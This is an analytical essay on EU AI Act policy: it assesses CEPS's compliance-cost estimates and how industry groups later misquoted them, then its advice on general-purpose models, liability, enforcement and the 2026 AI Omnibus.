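The Commission was too optimistic about what quality management systems would cost companies. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff explain that they left this cost out of the impact assessment because most companies making AI already had such systems, so including it would be "misleading". The Commission also told Tech Monitor that these companies would face no additional costs. But Renda and colleagues had estimated that upgrading an existing system and getting one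 product assessed would cost €117,750 to €174,800, and warned that the expense of setting up a system from scratch could keep small firms out of the market.

### How the figures have lasted

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, took up the dispute while the Parliament was working on its amendments. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (Voss, 2022), he asked the responsible committees to order a substitute assessment from the Parliament's own staff. He objected to the 10% share, the €32 wage and the omission of legal fees, and asked why nobody had estimated how much investment small firms would abandon. These were good questions, and several of them already appeared in the study.

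He was less careful with his own figures. In his request, he gave Mueller's "up to €400,000" as "at least €400,000" and described Mueller's small business with a turnover of €10 million as the average European small or medium-sized firm. According to the Commission's impact assessment, the average firm in this group produces only €174,000 of value a year. A bill of €400,000 would ruin such a firm, though few firms of that size are likely to develop high-risk AI.

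Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), written for the British government, cites Voss and makes the similar criticism that the EU study calculated only the cost of compliance. The consultancy's own model of AI regulation also covered companies leaving the market, higher prices, lower research spending and changes in consumer trust. This is a better way to judge a law, since trust can increase sales while costs reduce them. But it requires many more assumptions, and the consultancy described its results as indications rather than projections.

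Industry groups were still using the 2021 figures five years later. DIGITALEUROPE, the main trade association for digital industries in Europe, puts the annual cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion in *The Executive Brief* (2025), citing the CEPS study. In the study, €3.3 billion is the upper global estimate for 2025, and the figure for the EU is €726 million. The mistake is easy to make because the study's summary gives only the global range. The association's director general, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), then presented the same €3.3 billion as DIGITALEUROPE's own estimate in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*.

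The €31 billion in her headline almost certainly comes from Mueller. The article gives no source for it and does not mention it again, but it repeats his figures of a 20% fall in investment and a 40% loss of profits. It also gives €320,000 as the minimum initial cost for a 50-person company making products such as machines or medical devices, but this is the study's maximum for a company of that size with no quality management system. For a company that already has one, as most established makers of medical devices do, the study's range is €159,000 to €202,000.

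DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), published the day before her article, attributes the €319,000 to the Commission's impact assessment, but the Commission's figure for a small firm was €6,000 to €7,000 per system. The statement also cites a newer estimate of €600,000 from a March 2025 study for the German AI Association, made up of €300,000 in operating costs, €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. Bonefeld-Dahl's notes describe the €300,000 as an annual cost, so presenting the whole €600,000 as a start-up cost is misleading. Still, the estimate includes management time and specialist staff, which suggests that the earlier study's assumptions about labour were too low.

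Delays in putting the Act into practice have added costs that the 2021 study did not foresee. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), reports that missing standards, guidance and compliance tools have made the burden heavier than anticipated. In *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), the European Commission promises savings of up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure covers a whole package of digital reforms, including changes to the AI Act.

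## CEPS's advice on general-purpose models, liability and enforcement

CEPS's researchers kept publishing advice on the AI Act while the Parliament and the Council were amending it and after it became law. The advice is the authors' own, and it has not been entirely consistent over the years. Andrea Renda's OECD profile lists a seat on the international advisory board of STOA, the Parliament's panel on science and technology.

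### Dividing duties between model makers and their customers

The Commission's proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI models. It based the main duties on a system's intended purpose, and a model that can do many tasks has no single purpose. A company that sold such a model would therefore almost always have avoided the high-risk rules. The duties would have fallen on whichever firm built the model into, say, a tool for screening job applicants.

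On 30 September 2022, CEPS published *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, a paper on this problem by Renda and Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. Engler and Renda (2022) argued that the proposal assumed a simple chain, in which one company (the provider) develops a system and another (the user) uses it. They described seven arrangements that exist in practice, from a company that builds AI for its own warehouse to chains of three or more firms.

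Some of these arrangements assign the duties oddly. If a bank hires a contractor to build a credit-scoring system, the bank is legally the provider because it puts the system into service, so it has to document and test a system it may not fully understand. Engler and Renda warned that developers might choose to work as contractors to avoid the Act.

Engler and Renda were most worried about models that customers can reach only through an application programming interface (API). They thought a firm building a high-risk system on an API would find it very difficult, and sometimes impossible, to meet the Act's requirements. The customer sends text over the internet and gets text back but cannot look inside the model. It also pays by the amount of data, which makes thorough testing expensive. With its own copy of the model, the customer could examine it properly and retrain it.

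Engler and Renda divided the duties using the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's idea of the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can most easily spot a risk and reduce it. With general-purpose models, two companies often share this role. The maker knows how the model works but not what customers will do with it, while the customer knows the use and can watch the results but cannot explain the model's behaviour. They concluded that the firm selling the high-risk system should normally stay responsible for it, and that the model's maker should give that firm enough information to meet that responsibility.

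The Council was then considering a much stricter rule, which its French presidency had proposed in May 2022. Makers of general-purpose systems would have to meet many of the high-risk requirements themselves if their systems might be used in high-risk products. Almost any such system might be, so the rule would have covered nearly all of them except those from small and medium-sized firms. Engler and Renda objected that even a responsible, well-funded maker could not foresee and document every use. They suggested that makers state which uses they had designed their systems for and which they considered unsafe, and that makers could also sign a voluntary code of conduct. For models offered through an API, they said lawmakers could either require the maker to help its customers before and after their product went on sale, or encourage it to give them the model itself.

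The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of powerful AI, helped fund the paper, but the paper's recommendations were milder than the Council's text.

Engler and Renda's division of duties suits harms that depend on the use, such as unfair rejection of job applicants, better than harms that come from the model itself. If a model is good at breaking into computer networks, people can misuse it directly, with no firm in between to take responsibility. They paid little attention to such harms, which is understandable because their paper appeared two months before ChatGPT. They thought "multi-task" was a more accurate name than "general-purpose" for most of these models, and placed DeepMind's Gato, which could do 604 tasks, near the top of the range.

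### The 2023 negotiations and the final rules

ChatGPT made general-purpose models, also called foundation models, the hardest subject in the 2023 negotiations. According to Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on such models, the Parliament wanted binding requirements, while the Commission and the Council's Spanish presidency favoured two tiers of rules. France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation". The news agency Agence Europe reported that under their plan, makers would follow a code of conduct, publish data sheets covering intended uses and tests for bias, and face penalties only after repeated breaches. Engler and Renda's 2022 advice was closer to this plan than to the Parliament's position, although they had also suggested making some documentation compulsory.

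The negotiators agreed on two tiers in December 2023. Article 53 of the Act applies to general-purpose models as a whole. Makers must document the model for regulators, explain its abilities and limits to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 requires makers outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", meaning their abilities could cause large-scale harm. Article 51 presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 52 requires the maker to notify the Commission, but allows it to argue that its model does not belong in the tier. Article 55 requires the maker to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, to reduce the risks it finds, to report serious incidents and to protect the model against cyberattacks.

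Engler and Renda had proposed nothing like this upper tier. Its duties depend on what a model can do, whereas Renda's task force had wanted rules to depend on how a system is used. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the deal, also examines whether the new approach departs from the original proposal's risk-based design. The rest of the Act is closer to Engler and Renda's paper.

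| Engler and Renda's recommendation, 2022 | The AI Act |
|---|---|
| Discourage the use of models through an API in high-risk systems | No such rule, but suppliers and providers of high-risk systems must agree in writing on information and technical access (Article 25) |
| Ask model makers for soft commitments | Binding duties (Articles 53 and 55), with a voluntary code of practice as one way to show compliance (Article 56) |
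| Discourage high-risk software that customers train on their own data | No such rule |
| Exempt open-source AI | Partial exemptions (Articles 2, 53 and 54), which do not cover high-risk systems or models with systemic risk |
| Make clear who counts as the provider | A list of cases in which another firm takes over the provider's duties (Article 25) |
| Give users more duties, as the Parliament's draft did | Users must assign trained people to supervise high-risk systems and, in many cases, tell the people affected (Article 26) |

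The advice on APIs has aged worst. The leading US companies now offer their best models only through APIs, so discouraging API access would push high-risk systems towards weaker models. But the problem behind the advice remains, because Article 53 entitles customers to documents, which are a poor substitute for examining the model. In June 2026 the Brussels think tank CERRE was still recommending how companies should share this information, in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*.

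Engler and Renda argued that publishing a model as open source lets outsiders study and improve it, and that anyone who then used it for a high-risk purpose would still have to comply with the Act. They feared that unclear exemptions would discourage researchers from publishing models. However, anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and the maker cannot take it back. The final Act makes a reasonable compromise by withdrawing the open-source exemption from the most capable models.

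### Overlaps with other digital laws

*The AI Act and Emerging EU Digital Acquis* (Bogucki, Engler and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper from the same month, examined overlaps, gaps and inconsistencies between the AI Act and the EU's other digital laws. ("Acquis" is the EU's word for its existing body of law.) Engler and Renda cite it for the point that the Commission calls the Act "horizontal" although its duties apply only to certain categories of AI.

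Three years later, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) found many overlaps in the adopted law. Their study for the Parliament's industry committee, *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, gives the example of an organisation that must assess the same system twice, once for its effect on fundamental rights under the AI Act and once under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A company may also have to report one incident under both the AI Act and the EU's cybersecurity rules. They thought many of these duties were reasonable individually but expensive in combination, especially for small firms. This is why Renda recommends looking together at all the laws a firm must obey.

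Merging the duties would also have a drawback. The two assessments differ in scope and are overseen by different authorities, and a single form could easily become a data protection check with a few extra questions. Article 27 of the AI Act is a compromise that lets an organisation build on its data protection assessment and add what is missing. Graux and colleagues recommended starting with joint guidance from the regulators and considering a fuller consolidation of the laws later.

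### Liability

The AI Act is meant to prevent harm and does not settle who pays when harm occurs. In September 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier for victims to prove their case under national law. Under its main provisions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, courts could have ordered AI providers to hand over evidence and, under some conditions, would have presumed that the provider's fault caused the damage.

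In February 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among governments (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It formally withdrew the proposal in October.

Two weeks after the announcement, a CEPS commentary criticised the decision but also called the directive too cautious. CEPS's *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU's AI strategy* (2025) asked for a regulation, which would apply directly and replace the differing national rules. The defendant would have to disprove causation, and victims would have the lightest burden in cases involving the riskiest systems. Liability for banned systems would never require fault. Victims could also bring claims against the company that made the underlying model. The regulation would cover harms that existing rules leave out, such as discrimination and damage to reputation.

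The commentary's main argument was economic: a company selling AI across the EU faces 27 national liability systems, which a large American or Chinese firm can afford to navigate and a start-up cannot. Nannini's *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* makes the same case. The proposal to involve model makers also had support elsewhere. *Tackling AI liability*, the law firm Linklaters' summary of a study by the Parliament's research service, reports options that include presuming equal liability along the chain and banning contracts that stop customers from recovering their losses from suppliers.

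The Regulatory Scrutiny Board had already found a weakness in the argument about 27 systems. In its opinion, in the European Commission's *Impact assessment / Liability rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the Board pointed out that liability law is highly fragmented for other products too, and asked why the Commission wanted to harmonise it only for AI. It also noted that businesses, the supposed beneficiaries, were less positive about the plan than other groups. The European Parliament's internal market committee later called the directive "premature and unnecessary", according to the Parliament's record of the proposal, *AI liability directive*.

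The economic benefits are very uncertain. The CEPS commentary cites a 2020 estimate from the Parliament's research service that new liability rules could add up to €498.3 billion to the EU economy. The Commission's draft assessment estimated that the AI market would gain only €500 million to €1.1 billion in value, and the Board was not convinced even of that. The larger figure includes wider effects such as fewer accidents, and the two studies assessed different rules, but the estimates differ by a factor of several hundred, which is a good reason not to base the case for new rules on either.

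The remaining law is the revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product (Article 4). It lets courts order the disclosure of evidence and, in difficult cases, presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm (Articles 9 and 10). It covers injury, damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of data (Article 6), but not discrimination. A job applicant rejected by a biased system can use EU equality law, which already moves part of the burden of proof to the employer, but that law does not help much against the company that made the system.

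In 2019 Renda thought the old product liability rules were largely adequate if the EU clarified them. From June to October 2025 he chaired a new CEPS task force on liability. Its prospectus, *The European approach to liability for the AI Age*, describes a "critical gap" in the law. Its stated aim is EU-wide minimum standards that complement national rules, which is much less than the regulation in the February commentary. The smaller aim seems realistic, since governments had been unable to agree even on the narrower directive.

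### Enforcement and the limits of EU law

By 2026, CEPS's published advice had moved from the wording of the AI Act to whether anyone could enforce it. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI*, a CEPS commentary from June 2026, was prompted by Claude Mythos, a model that the US company Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking abilities. The commentary argues that withholding such a model helps only until someone publishes an equally capable open one. It puts this delay at six months without giving a source, and even its pessimistic scenario allows 18 months.

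The commentary calls the Act's treatment of open models sensible and says there is little need for new legal text. Its first recommendation is that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, should be able to test the models' hacking abilities itself instead of relying on developers' reports. The EU's cybersecurity agency had spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to Mythos.

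The Act already gives the Commission the necessary powers. The Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it (Article 92) and fine the maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). According to Agence Europe, Lucilla Sioli, head of the AI Office, told members of the Parliament that these powers would begin on 2 August 2026. However, Graux and colleagues had warned that the AI Office lacked a protected budget and that its place inside the Commission raised doubts about its independence.

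The commentary's other request, for duties on platforms that host open models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, is harder to defend. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025, Italy banned its app within 72 hours, but anyone could still download the model. The commentary uses this to show that the platforms matter, but it also says that files spread through mirror sites and torrents, which these duties would not reach. The duties might stop casual users but probably not a determined attacker. The EU's Digital Services Act also already requires hosting services to deal with reports of illegal content, although the commentary suggests that the platforms are unregulated.

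The same difficulty limits the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules through companies and governments abroad. In 2019 Renda hoped that a united EU would lead on global rules for AI. Some of this hope remains in the 2026 commentary, whose middle scenario has open-model developers adopting safer habits partly because they want access to the European market. Market access gives the EU influence over a company with European customers, but very little over one that only puts a model file online.

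The commentary also discusses the risk of depending on American companies. According to the commentary, the US government ordered Mythos and a more restricted version, Fable 5, offline worldwide in June 2026, and Europe had no say. Rules can do little about this. Renda has separately proposed one large European programme that would combine an "AI moonshot", an idea from the research network CLAIRE, with a public fund for digital infrastructure.

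### The AI Omnibus

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025. The Parliament and the Council agreed on it on 7 May 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. It keeps the Act's basic structure but delays the high-risk rules until December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The amendments follow CEPS's advice in part. They give the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, including supervision of many systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes. This is in line with the June commentary's call for a stronger AI Office, although more responsibility will not help without more technical staff. The Omnibus puts no new duties on platforms that host open models. It introduces new regulatory sandboxes;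 Renda recommended sandboxes in 2019, and Article 57 already required every EU country to provide them.

Fazlioglu reports that the Omnibus also reduces duplication between the AI Act and product safety rules. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that more companies may now process sensitive personal data to look for bias. This settles a conflict, because the GDPR restricts the use of such data, but a company can hardly check whether its system treats ethnic groups differently without knowing who belongs to them. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) still calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly gained time.

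The delay fits awkwardly with the division of duties that Engler and Renda wanted. Model makers have had to supply information to their customers since August 2025, but the high-risk system duties that this information is supposed to help customers meet will not start until December 2027 at the earliest. The Commission also proposed the Omnibus without a full impact assessment, a practice that Renda and Marcus had criticised in their 2025 prospectus on digital law.
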